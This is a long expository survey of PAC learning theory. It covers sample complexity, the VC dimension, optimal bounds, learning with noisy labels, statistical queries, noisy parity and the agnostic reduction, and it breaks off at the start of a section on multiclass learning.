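# PAC learning since Valiant (1984): noise, many labels, unlabelled data, active learning, limited memory, privacy and replicability

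## Valiant's model and how many examples ordinary learning needs

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning from examples. A learner gets a finite number of labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and must produce a rule for labelling new ones. The central question is how many examples the learner needs before its rule is very likely to be almost right. The model grew out of a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and became the foundation of computational learning theory, the part of theoretical computer science that treats learning as a problem of probability and algorithms.

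Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, wanted to do for learning what computability theory had done for calculation, by writing down a precise model and then finding its limits. In the ordinary version of the model, as textbooks now give it, every label is correct, there are only two possible labels, the learner may store every example, and its output may reveal what those examples were. Four decades of later work have changed these favourable assumptions one at a time, and the ordinary case is the baseline for measuring how much harder each change makes learning.

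### The definition

An *instance* is whatever needs a label, usually a string of n bits or a point on a line. A *rule* gives each instance the label 0 or 1. The true rule f belongs to a set of rules called the *concept class*, or just the class. The learner is given the class but not told which member is f. It is also not told the probability distribution D from which instances are drawn, and D can be any distribution. An example is a random instance from D together with the label that f gives it. The learner receives m independent examples and outputs a rule h. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh instance from D.

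An algorithm is a *PAC learner* for the class if, for every f in the class and every distribution D, its output has error at most α with probability at least 1 − β. The *sample complexity* of the class is the smallest m for which some algorithm achieves this at the given α and β.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why both tolerances must be positive. α must be positive because a learner could rule out very rare corner cases only by seeing almost every instance, and β must be positive because any random sample may be unrepresentative. The learner must cope with every distribution, which is feasible because the new instances come from the same distribution as the examples. In Servedio's illustration, an animal that has learned on the savannah which plants are good to eat has no guarantee in a rain forest. The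 setting is *realizable* when f is promised to belong to the class. Without that promise it is *agnostic*, and the learner is compared with the best rule in the class.

Two classes recur in nearly every variant of the model. *Thresholds* are rules on an ordered line that label points 1 from some cut-off onward and 0 before it. A learner can put its cut-off at the smallest instance with label 1, or label everything 0 if it has seen no 1s. All its mistakes then lie between the true cut-off and that instance. If even one example lands in the stretch of probability α that starts at the true cut-off, the error is at most α. All m examples miss this stretch with probability (1 − α)^m, which is at most e^(−αm). This bound falls to β once m reaches (1/α)ln(1/β), however many points the line has. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the values used below unless stated otherwise, that makes 30 examples.

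*Parities* are rules on n-bit strings. Each has a hidden subset of the n positions and outputs 1 if the bits in those positions have an odd sum. A guess that is wrong about even one position disagrees with the true rule on exactly half of all strings, so a learner can't approach the rule through gradually better guesses. It can find the rule by solving equations instead. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknown bits sᵢ, with arithmetic modulo 2. For n = 3, suppose the string 110 has label 1, 011 has label 0 and 100 has label 1. These give s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so s₂ = s₃ = 0 and the rule just copies the first bit. Gaussian elimination solves such systems quickly for any n.

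### A worked case: conjunctions

A conjunction is an AND of *literals*, each a bit or its negation, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off". The learner starts with all 2n literals for n bits, a contradictory rule that labels everything 0. It ignores negative examples. For each positive example, it deletes every literal that the example contradicts. With n = 4, the positive example 1100 removes "bit 1 is off", "bit 2 is off", "bit 3 is on" and "bit 4 is on". A second positive example, 1010, removes "bit 2 is on" and "bit 3 is off", leaving "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off".

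The learner never deletes a literal of the true conjunction, because every positive example satisfies all of them. Its rule therefore always contains every literal of the true conjunction, so its only possible error is labelling a true 1 as 0.

How many examples does this take? One answer looks at the literals individually. Call a literal costly if a random example has probability at least α/2n of being positive and contradicting it. When no costly literal survives, each surviving superfluous literal adds less than α/2n to the error, and since there are at most 2n of them the total stays below α. A given costly literal survives m examples with probability at most (1 − α/2n)^m, which is at most e^(−αm/2n). The chance that any of them survives is therefore at most 2n·e^(−αm/2n), and this is at most β when

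m ≥ (2n/α) ln(2n/β).

For n = 10 that comes to 200 × ln 400, or 1,199 examples. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the same argument for boxes in n-dimensional space in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). The learner outputs the tightest box around the positive examples, and the box's 2n faces take the place of the literals.

The other answer forgets what conjunctions are and only counts them. Let H be the finite set of rules that the learner might output, and suppose that its output always fits all the examples. Fix one rule in H with error above α. It fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − α)^m ≤ e^(−αm). The chance that any bad rule in H fits them all is at most |H|·e^(−αm), and this is at most β when

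m ≥ (1/α)(ln|H| + ln(1/β)).

Each of the n bits can appear plain, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3ⁿ conjunctions, plus one that is always false. For n = 10 that makes 59,050 conjunctions, and the bound is 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 140 examples.

The literal-by-literal argument therefore guarantees the algorithm's accuracy with 1,199 examples, and the counting argument guarantees it with 140. The first number is larger because the literal-by-literal argument holds each of the 20 literals to its own error allowance of 0.005, and because it multiplies the confidence term ln(1/β) by 2n, whereas the counting argument only adds that term. But the literal-by-literal argument also works for boxes in real space, where the counting argument gives no bound because there are infinitely many boxes. For the 2ⁿ parities on n = 10 bits, the counting argument gives 100 examples.

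### The VC dimension

There are also infinitely many thresholds on the real line, yet 30 examples are enough to learn one, so the number of rules is evidently the wrong thing to measure. A sample of m points can only distinguish rules that label those points differently, and thresholds can label m distinct points in only m + 1 of the 2^m possible ways.

A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules produce every possible labelling of that set. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, written d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced the idea in 1971 while studying how fast observed frequencies approach true probabilities.

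Thresholds have d = 1. A single point can get either label, but of two points the left one cannot get 1 while the right one gets 0. Intervals, which label 1 everything between two ends, have d = 2. Any two points can get all four labellings, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and misses the middle one. Unions of up to s intervals have d = 2s, and if the number of intervals is unlimited, d is infinite. Parities have d = n. The n strings with a single 1 form a shattered set, because the label of the i-th string is sᵢ and the hidden subset can be any subset. No larger set can be shattered, because shattering d points takes 2^d different rules and there are only 2ⁿ parities. The same argument shows that d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules in any finite class.

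Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. To see why an infinite dimension prevents learning, suppose the class shatters a set of 2m points. Let D be the uniform distribution on that set, and choose the true rule by tossing a coin for each point's label. After m examples, at least half of the points remain unseen. The examples contain no information about the labels of those points, so any prediction there is wrong half the time. The expected error of any learner is therefore at least one quarter. If the VC dimension is infinite, such a set exists for every m, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a low error.

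The other half uses an argument of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Suppose the learner's rule fits all m examples and yet has error above α. On a further m imaginary examples, the rule would typically make about αm mistakes. But all 2m examples are random draws, so any division of them into a real half and an imaginary half is as likely as any other. If a labelling makes k mistakes on the 2m points, the chance that they all fall into the imaginary half is at most 2^(−k). We then add up these chances over all the labellings that the class can produce on 2m points. With finite d, the number of labellings grows only like a polynomial in m of degree d, while the chance for each shrinks exponentially in m, so the total tends to zero. It follows that a number of examples of order (d log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α is enough for *any* learner that always outputs a rule of the class consistent with the examples.

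With explicit constants, Blumer and colleagues' version is the larger of (4/α)log₂(2/β) and (8d/α)log₂(13/α). That gives 562 examples for thresholds and 5,618 for 10-bit parities, compared with the 30 and 100 found above. General bounds like this are useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows, but they shouldn't be used to decide how many to collect.

### The optimal count

Two terms of that general bound are certainly necessary. The confidence term is needed because the sample may contain no example from a region that matters. Suppose two rules differ only on a region of probability just above α. A deterministic learner that has seen no example from the region will label it the same way whichever rule is true, so it will be wrong for one of them. Blumer and colleagues used this to prove a lower bound of ((1 − α)/α)ln(1/β) examples. For thresholds the bound is 27, so the simple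 learner, which uses 30 examples, is already close to the best possible.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues established the dimension term in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989). Their proof uses a shattered set of d points, with nearly all the probability on one point and a small multiple of α spread over the remaining d − 1. The learner has to see a good share of these rare points, and it sees one only about once in every 1/α examples. This gives a lower bound of (d − 1)/(32α) examples for small α and β. The best lower bound known before this contained d without the factor 1/α.

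Lower bound and upper bound then differed by a factor of log(1/α) on the dimension term, and the gap stood for a quarter of a century. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed it from above. The sample complexity of a class with VC dimension d is, up to constant factors,

(d + log(1/β))/α.

Some learners that fit every example do need the extra logarithm, so a tighter proof could not remove it for all of them. Consider the class that contains the rule "everything is 0" and, for each instance, the rule that labels only that instance 1. Its VC dimension is 1. Suppose the truth is "everything is 0", D is uniform on 99 instances, and α = 0.01. A sensible learner answers "everything is 0" until it sees a 1, and 300 examples are enough for it. Another learner always places a 1 on some instance that it has not yet seen. Its rule fits the data just as well, but until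 all 99 instances have appeared it is wrong on an instance of probability 1/99, slightly more than α. Seeing all 99 with 95 percent probability takes about 750 examples. The logarithm arises because seeing every one of n equally likely instances takes about n ln n random draws on average.

A majority vote fixes this even if we don't know which learners are bad. The same learner fits one rule to each of three separate blocks of the sample, and the three rules label new instances by majority. The vote is wrong on an instance only if at least two of the rules are wrong there, and rules from independent blocks are seldom wrong on the same instance. Suppose that each block has m examples and the first rule errs on a region of probability p. About pm examples of the second block land in that region, and the second rule fits all of them, so its error inside the region is at most of order (d log(pm/d)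 + log(1/β))/(pm). Multiplying by p gives the probability that both rules are wrong, and p then cancels everywhere except inside the logarithm. Since p is at most about (d/m)log(m/d), the original logarithmic factor shrinks to the logarithm of a logarithm. Hans Simon found this argument in 2015 and repeated it with more and more voters until the factor was very nearly constant. Hanneke removed the factor altogether by using overlapping parts of the sample, chosen recursively, so that each voter is trained on far more of the data.

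Hanneke's method uses m^(log₄3) voters for m examples, according to *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), which makes 243 voters for 1,024 examples. Bagging, the long-standing practice of training voters on random resamples of the data, needs only on the order of log(m/β), and Kasper Green Larsen proved in 2023 that it is also optimal. In 2024, researchers conjectured that three voters might be enough, but they could prove the optimal bound only for the average error. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026). Their proof considers the probability that two rules both err on all of q random instances. Because the rules are trained on independent blocks of data, this probability is exactly the square of the probability for one rule, which is small enough to remove the logarithmic factors from the bound.

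Their constant is 10⁷, so for thresholds the theorem requires about 400 million examples, although 30 are enough. The theorem establishes the order of growth but not the number of examples needed in practice. A voting learner may also output a function outside the class. For example, the majority vote of the intervals [0, 3], [0, 1] and [2, 3] is two separate intervals, so it is not in the class of intervals. A learner is called *proper* if its output always belongs to the class, and voting learners in general are not proper.

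### What Valiant actually defined

Valiant's 1984 paper, which most accounts credit with the model above, defines a different one. Its learner calls a routine named EXAMPLES, which returns random instances from a distribution over the *positive* instances only. It may also call ORACLE, which returns the label of any instance the learner chooses. The learner's output must never label 1 anything that the true rule labels 0, though it may miss a small fraction of the true 1s. Valiant noted that other settings might allow errors on both sides, with a second distribution over the negatives, but did not pursue this because the classes in the paper did not need it. A single parameter sets both the allowed error and the allowed probability of failure, and the learner must be proper and run in polynomial time.

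In related early work, Valiant defended using a distribution over positive examples only, on the grounds that one may want to discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes without having to discuss that of non-elephants. In the 1989 paper by Blumer and colleagues, the learner instead receives positive and negative examples from one distribution and has no oracle.

The conjunction learner fits both settings, since it uses only positive examples and never produces a false positive. It is the simplest case of Valiant's learner for formulas that AND together clauses of at most k literals each. Valiant's analysis differs from both analyses above. As long as the error exceeds α, each new example has a chance greater than α of forcing at least one deletion. At most 2n deletions are possible, so they must eventually stop. With both tolerances at 0.05 and n = 10, Valiant's general lemma gives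 920 examples, compared with 280 from counting rules and about 2,400 from the literal-by-literal bound.

Thresholds and parities are also easy to learn in the 1984 model. A learner that uses the smallest positive example as its threshold makes no false positives, and a parity can be identified with n questions, one for each string with a single 1. By the mid-1990s, researchers had determined which classes are learnable without questions. The same problem for Valiant's original model, which allows questions, remained open until *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) solved it for rules on n-bit strings, without requiring properness or polynomial running time. Learnable here means that the number of examples and questions grows at most polynomially in n, 1/α and 1/β. Some such limit is needed because a learner with 2ⁿ questions could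 ask about every string.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable in Valiant's model if and only if every set S of strings that some rule in the class labels entirely 1 has an *adaptive-query compression scheme* of size polynomial in n. Such a scheme is a plan of questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, such that every rule in the class that agrees with all the answers labels all of S as 1. Its size is the largest number of questions it can require.

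A scheme leads directly to a learner. The learner collects positive examples, asks the questions that certify them, and outputs 1 on exactly those strings that all surviving rules label 1. False positives cannot occur, since the true rule is among the survivors. A counting argument again bounds the 1s that the output misses. A record of at most q questions and answers about n-bit strings can take at most about 2^((n+1)(q+1)) forms, so there are at most that many possible outputs, and a sample of order (nq + log(1/β))/α is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The converse is harder to prove. It starts from a learner that uses m examples and questions at α = β = 1/20 and extracts a scheme of size on the order of m²n².

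The model lies strictly between PAC learning and learning from positive examples alone in difficulty. A class of only 2ⁿ + 1 rules on n-bit strings shows that it is harder than PAC learning: the rule that labels every string 1 and, for each string, the rule that labels every string 1 except that one. The VC dimension is 1, so a PAC learner needs few examples. Suppose the true rule labels every string 1, D is uniform and n = 10. Any string that the learner has neither seen nor asked about might be the single exception, so labelling it 1 risks a false positive. To label 90 percent of the 1,024 strings 1 without that risk, the learner must have seen or asked about 922 of them, and the same proportion holds for every n.

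Combining this class with thresholds gives a class for which questions really help. Let x be the number given by the first n − 1 bits of a string. When the last bit is 0, rule i labels everything 1 except x = i. When the last bit is 1, it labels 1 exactly the numbers from i upward. Learning from positive examples alone is as hard as before, because D may never produce a string whose last bit is 1. With questions, the learner can use the threshold half to run a binary search for i among the numbers in its sample. After roughly log₂ m questions, it knows that i lies between two neighbouring sample values. It then labels 0 only the doubtful strings in that gap. Since no example fell into the gap, its probability is very likely below α.

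A halfspace labels 1 everything on one side of a flat boundary. In real space of two or more dimensions, halfspaces are not learnable from positive examples alone, but Hanneke and colleagues show that they become learnable if the learner may also ask for the labels of points it chooses. In the plane, the learner takes the convex hull of the positive examples. At each corner, it extends the two adjoining edges and adds a third line to form a triangle around the whole sample. At least one of these triangles lies entirely within the true halfplane, and the learner can confirm this by asking about its three vertices. In n dimensions the method uses a number of examples of order (n² log n · log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α, though its running time is not polynomial. If the halfspaces apply only to n-bit strings, and the learner may ask only about such strings, they are no longer learnable, because a halfspace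 can cut off any single corner of the cube and so the halfspaces include the class of single exceptions. For infinite domains, there is still no full characterisation of the classes that are learnable from positive examples and questions.

### Examples and computing time

A class can need few examples and still be impractical to learn, because finding a rule that fits them may take too long. For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, the logarithm of their number is polynomial in n, so by the counting bound polynomially many examples are enough. But the obvious way to find a fitting circuit is to try them all, and cryptography suggests that no much better way exists. A pseudorandom function family consists of 2ⁿ rules, one for each n-bit key, which are quick to compute but which no fast algorithm can tell from random labelling. For n = 256 the counting bound gives 1,805 examples, the same as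 for 256-bit parities. Gaussian elimination learns the parities quickly, but if the pseudorandom rules are what cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them, even one that may ask for labels. Valiant had already made this connection in 1984. Michael Kearns and Valiant then showed, in work first published in 1989, that if certain problems behind public-key cryptography are hard, such as breaking the RSA cipher, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn Boolean formulas or finite automata, whatever form its output takes. Other classes are hard to learn only when the output must take a particular form. Servedio gives the example of rules that OR together three conjunctions. A proper learner cannot find them in polynomial time unless the complexity classes NP and RP coincide, which few believe, but a learner that may answer with an AND of three-literal clauses learns them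 easily. The later sections concern sample counts unless they say otherwise.

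## Learning when labels are wrong

Every learner described so far relies on correct labels, and a single wrong label can spoil its output. One negative example mislabelled as positive can make the conjunction learner delete literals of the true rule, which it never restores. Wrong labels raise the number of examples needed only moderately, whatever the class, but their effect on computing time depends on the class and seems to be drastic for parities.

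Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed the mildest model of error in 1988. The true rule f still belongs to the class, but each label is flipped independently with probability η, a constant below one half. The learner must still come within error α of f itself. At η = 1/2 the labels would contain no information about f.

The agnostic model, which Kearns, Schapire and Sellie introduced in 1994, building on Haussler's 1992 work, does not assume a true rule. Examples come from an arbitrary distribution over pairs of an instance and a label, so the same instance may appear with both labels. If *opt* is the smallest error of any rule in the class on this distribution, the learner must output a rule, inside or outside the class, with error at most *opt* + α. One can also picture an adversary corrupting a true rule's labels on a fraction *opt* of the examples.

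Valiant had considered a harsher kind of noise in 1985, in which an adversary replaces the whole example, both instance and label, with probability η. Servedio cites a result of Kearns and Li that, under a mild condition on the class, no learner can reach error α if η exceeds 2α/(1 + 2α). For α = 0.1, this limit is one example in six. With random label flips, by contrast, a learner that sees enough examples can reach any α at any flip rate below 1/2.

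### The price in examples

With clean labels, one mistake proves that a rule is wrong, and a rule with error α makes a mistake about once every 1/α examples. In the agnostic model, even the best rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare how often rules make them, and small differences take many examples to detect.

The smallest possible case has a single instance and two rules, one that labels it 0 and one that labels it 1. Each label is the toss of an unknown coin, which lands 1 with probability either 0.55 or 0.45. The better rule errs 45 percent of the time and the other 55 percent, so a learner must identify the coin to get within less than α = 0.1 of the best error. After m tosses, the count of the more likely side exceeds m/2 by 0.05m on average, while chance typically moves the count by about √m/2 in either direction. These amounts are equal at m = 100, and identifying the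 coin with 95 percent confidence takes about 270 tosses. For α = 0.01, the probabilities are 0.505 and 0.495, and the learner needs about 27,000 tosses. Making α ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many examples because the average excess grows in proportion to m and the chance variation only in proportion to √m. Counting which side came up more often is the best possible test for two such coins, so every learner needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to 1/α².

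Counting rules gives an upper bound of the same order. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, implies that a given rule's error rate on m examples differs from its true error by more than α/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mα²/2). If no rule in a finite class H strays that far, the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample has error at most opt + α. This happens with probability at least 1 − β when

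m ≥ (2/α²)(ln|H| + ln(2/β)).

That comes to 2,935 examples for 10-bit conjunctions, compared with 140 for clean labels, and 2,124 for 10-bit parities, compared with 100. When the class is infinite, the VC dimension d again replaces ln|H|, and the agnostic sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/β))/α². The same classes are therefore learnable whether or not some rule in the class labels every example correctly.

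Random flips at a fixed rate are cheaper, because they do not bring the labels arbitrarily close to a fair coin. Suppose a rule h has error p ≥ α. It differs from f only on a region of probability p, and there each label agrees with f with probability 1 − η. So h can do as well as f on the sample only if at least half of the labels from that region are flipped. For k labels, the chance of that is at most (2√(η(1 − η)))^k. Averaging over the number of examples that fall into the region, and adding up over all the rules in H, shows that

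m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/β)) / (α(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))

examples are enough. At η = 0.1 the factor in the inner bracket is 0.4, so 10-bit parities need 249 examples, two and a half times the clean number, and the cost in α is still 1/α. As η approaches 1/2 the requirement grows like 1/(1 − 2η)², and at η = 0.4 it is already about 4,900. This growth is unavoidable, since on the disputed region the learner is again telling two coins apart, with probabilities η and 1 − η.

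### Statistical queries

These counts assume that the learner compares every rule in the class with the data, which for 100-bit conjunctions means about 5 × 10⁴⁷ rules. A fast learner needs another way to handle flipped labels, and Kearns found a general one in the 1990s by restricting the information the learner receives.

In Kearns's *statistical-query* model, the learner requests approximate averages instead of seeing individual examples. It submits a function φ that assigns 0 or 1 to each pair of an instance and a label, together with a tolerance τ. An oracle returns a number within τ of the average of φ(x, f(x)) over the distribution, where f is the target function. The learner must succeed whichever number in that range the oracle returns. Given correctly labelled examples, a learner can simulate the oracle by averaging φ over a sample of order 1/τ².

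Any learner that works this way also survives random flips. Let P be the average that it wants and N the average that it observes on noisy examples. Each noisy label is right with probability 1 − η, so N = (1 − η)P + ηQ, where Q is the average that would result if every label were reversed. The sum P + Q is the average of φ(x, 0) + φ(x, 1). This quantity, R, does not involve the true labels at all, so the learner can estimate it from the instances alone. Substituting Q = R − P gives

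P = (N − ηR)/(1 − 2η).

Noise shifts and shrinks every average by an amount the learner can compute and undo if it knows the noise rate η. Undoing the shrinkage means dividing by 1 − 2η, which magnifies sampling errors, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples. If η is unknown, the learner can try a grid of values and keep the output that disagrees least with fresh noisy labels. A rule's rate of disagreement with noisy labels is η plus (1 − 2η) times its error, so less disagreement means less error.

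To learn a conjunction on n = 10 bits, the learner asks, for each of the 20 literals, how often a random example is positive and contradicts the literal. The correct answer is 0 for every literal in the true conjunction. With τ = 0.0025, the learner deletes every literal whose answer exceeds 0.0025. This keeps all the true literals, and each superfluous literal that survives adds at most 0.005 to the error, for a total of at most 0.1. If η = 0.1 and a true literal is false in half of all instances, mislabelled examples contradict it 5 percent of the time, and the original algorithm would wrongly delete it. With R = 0.5, the formula subtracts 0.05, and the corrected answer is 0.

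Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample of about 836,000 noisy examples for these 20 estimates. A learner that compares all 59,050 conjunctions needs only 350, but the number it must compare triples with every added bit, while the query learner's running time grows polynomially in n.

Kearns showed that most of the fast PAC algorithms then known have statistical-query versions, and proved that one well-known algorithm cannot have one. Avrim Blum and colleagues later found a statistical-query algorithm for halfspaces, so that class can be learned quickly even when some labels are flipped at random.

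### Parities: easy from examples, hard from averages

In Gaussian elimination, each example is an equation in the unknown bits sᵢ. Suppose n = 4 and the learner sees 1101 with label 0, 0110 with label 1, 1011 with label 1, 0101 with label 1 and 0111 with label 0. The equations are:

- s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 0
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1
- s₂ + s₄ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0

Adding two equations modulo 2 cancels any variable that appears in both. Adding the first to the third gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, which the learner already has, so the third example was redundant. Adding the second to the last gives s₄ = 1. The fourth equation then gives s₂ = 0, the second gives s₃ = 1, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the rule is the parity of bits 1, 3 and 4.

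With uniform inputs, about n examples are enough to learn an n-bit parity. A wrong parity errs on half of all strings, so it fits m clean examples with probability 2^(−m). There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong parities, so the chance that any of them fits n + t examples is below 2^(−t). Taking t = 5 brings this chance under 0.05, which means 15 examples for 10 bits and 261 for 256 bits. Fewer than n examples can never identify the rule for certain, since each label supplies at most one bit of information. Gaussian elimination needs to store about n² bits of equations, and Ran Raz proved in 2017 that any learner with less than quadratic memory needs exponentially many examples. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) describes his result as the first of many similar bounds.

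If one label in the example is flipped, so that 0111 has label 1, elimination gives s₄ = 0, s₂ = 1, s₃ = 0 and s₁ = 1, which is the parity of bits 1 and 2. This rule is wrong on half of all strings, but it fits all five examples, including the redundant one, so the error cannot be detected from them.

Statistical queries do not help the learner here, because distinct parities are uncorrelated. Suppose the inputs are uniform and the labels are written as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. Two distinct parities agree on exactly half of the strings, so the average of their product is 0. Any query φ splits into a part that ignores the label and a part b(x) times the label, where b(x) is half the difference between φ(x, 0) and φ(x, 1) and so lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The correct answer depends on the hidden parity only through its correlation with b. The 2ⁿ parities behave like perpendicular axes,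 so by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of their correlations with b add up to the average of b², which is at most 1/4. So at most 1/(4τ²) parities have a correlation with b larger than τ in absolute value. If the hidden parity is any other, the oracle may return the average of the label-free part, and the learner learns only that the hidden parity is not one of these few.

With τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most 250,000 candidates. For n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates, so eliminating them all takes at least about 5 × 10²⁴ queries. In general the learner needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats parities as the standard example that separates learners given raw examples from learners given only averages. The proof does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, but it applies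 only to learners given averages. Private algorithms, for instance, can learn parities from clean labels.

### Noisy parity

A learner that sees raw examples has more options than one limited to the oracle, even when labels are flipped. For parities with n = 256, η = 0.25 and uniform inputs, every wrong parity disagrees with the hidden one with probability p = 1/2. By the counting argument for random flips, about 2,700 examples then determine the hidden parity, but finding it among 2²⁵⁶ candidates is difficult.

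One approach is to draw 256 examples, assume that all their labels are right, run the elimination and test the result. All the labels are right with probability 0.75²⁵⁶, so this takes about 2¹⁰⁶ attempts. Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published a better method in 2003. Errors compound when noisy equations are added, and the sum of t of them is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^t/2. At η = 0.25, the sum of two is correct with probability 0.625, and the sum of a hundred with probability barely above 1/2. Ordinary elimination adds far too many equations, so the 2003 algorithm uses an enormous number of examples to isolate each unknown bit by adding only a few.

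For n = 256, the algorithm splits the positions into four blocks of 64. It sorts the examples by their last 64 bits and, in each group that shares those bits, adds one member to all the others, which cancels the last block. It then does the same for the third block and the second. Each remaining equation is a sum of eight original ones and involves only the first 64 positions. With a few times 2⁶⁴ examples, one of these equations probably contains a single unknown bit, and the value it gives for that bit is correct with probability 1/2 + 1/512. A majority vote over about a million such values, each from a separate batch, determines the bit. The algorithm uses roughly 2⁸⁶ examples in total, and its running time is similar.

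This is infeasible in practice but far below 2²⁵⁶. In general, the algorithm uses (log n)/2 blocks and takes 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and steps. The method also shows that noise-tolerant learning is possible without statistical queries. If the hidden subset is restricted to the first k = log n · log log n positions, the running time 2^(O(k/log k)) is polynomial in n, but there are 2^k possible parities, too many to learn with polynomially many statistical queries.

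In 2005 Vadim Lyubashevsky reduced the number of examples to n^(1+γ), for any small constant γ, but with a longer running time of 2^(O(n/log log n)). His algorithm makes the extra examples it needs by adding together small random sets of the real ones. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, describe these two algorithms as still the best known after more than twenty years. They also looked for evidence that no faster one exists, which is commonly done by showing that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful general family of optimisation methods, fails on a problem. This family accounts for the best known algorithms when each equation involves only a few unknowns. For dense equations, they proved that it does worse than an algorithm built on the 2003 idea, so its failure there is little evidence about what other algorithms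 can do.

The running time also depends on the noise rate η. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), the best running time is about e^(ηn), up to a constant in the exponent, when η is well below 1/log n. Repeated elimination achieves this, since a batch of n examples is clean with probability about e^(−ηn). Researchers conjecture that the problem stays hard even at η near 1/√n. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this a foundational assumption in cryptography, with uses from symmetric-key primitives to public-key encryption.

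Under uniform inputs, agnostic parity learning is not much harder than parity learning with randomly flipped labels, even though its wrong labels can depend on the instance. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) cites a known reduction from the first problem to the second, so the 2003 algorithm gives a subexponential method for both.

### From a clean learner to an agnostic one

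Noisy parity is learnable from few examples and apparently not in reasonable time. The same split appears for classes in general. The classical proof that clean and agnostic learning are possible for the same classes goes through the VC dimension, and it breaks down in variants of the model that have no such dimension. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, replace it with a reduction that uses the clean learner as a black box:

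1. Draw a sample of instances without labels, and a separate sample of labelled examples.
2. Label the first sample in every way that some rule in the class allows, and run the clean learner on each labelling.
3. Output whichever of the resulting rules makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled sample.

This works because one of the labellings in step 2 is the one that h*, the best rule in the class, would give. On that run, the clean learner receives exactly the data it would receive if h* were the truth, so its output is very likely close to h*. The algorithm does not need to identify that run, since step 3 only needs a good candidate to be somewhere on the list. For a different sample, some other rule in the class might have no close candidate, but this does not matter because h* is fixed before the sample is drawn.

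For thresholds at α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a clean learner given half of each tolerance needs (1/0.05) ln 40, or 74, instances. Thresholds can label these in 75 ways, so there are at most 75 candidates. By Hoeffding's inequality, choosing among them with the other half of each tolerance takes about 7,000 labelled examples. In general, if the clean learner needs m₀ examples, there are at most 2^(m₀) labellings. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so the agnostic learner needs on the order of (m₀ + log(1/β))/α² examples. For a class of VC dimension d, there are far fewer labellings, and the result is within a logarithmic factor of the optimum.

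Since the argument assumes only that the class has a clean learner, it also covers learners that work only for certain distributions of instances, a setting where no combinatorial dimension can determine what is learnable. Hopkins and colleagues extend it to malicious noise, to learners that must withstand small changes to the instances, and to statistical queries. It can fail with infinitely many labels, because a label can encode the whole true rule in its far decimal places. One clean label is then enough to learn the rule, but the slightest noise erases the code. For privacy, the reduction gives only a weaker guarantee, which treats the unlabelled sample as public. The equivalence fails when the goal is to learn a probability distribution rather than a labelling rule.

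The reduction can be slow. For example, parities on 100 bits produce 2¹⁰⁰ labellings of a sample large enough to identify the right parity, so the reduction runs Gaussian elimination 2¹⁰⁰ times, which is no better than trying every parity. A few classes, such as thresholds, produce only a short list of labellings. No general reduction can be fast unless P = NP, because halfspaces are easy to learn from clean labels but NP-hard to learn agnostically when the output must be a halfspace. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie showed that a fast agnostic learner for conjunctions would yield a fast learner, from clean labels, for ORs of polynomially many conjunctions. Valiant raised the problem of learning these ORs in 1984, and nobody has solved it. Even for conjunctions, the best agnostic algorithm that Servedio reports takes time n^(O(√(n log(1/α)))), whereas learning them from clean labels takes a single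 pass over the examples.

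## Learning with many labels or real-valued answers

The learners described so far choose between two labels. A program that names the object in a photograph chooses among thousands, and one that predicts the shape of a protein has no natural limit on its possible answers. When the number of labels is fixed and finite, the two-label theory carries over with modest changes. A central result of that theory is that, for a class of finite VC dimension, every learner whose rule fits the data succeeds with close to the optimal number of examples. This result fails when the number of labels is unbounded, because one learner that fits the data can succeed on a class where another fails completely.

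### Fitting the data is not enough

*Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) gives a class that shows the failure. The class has one rule for each subset A of 1,000 points. The rule labels each point in A with the name of the set A and every other point with 0, so a single label other than 0 reveals the whole rule.

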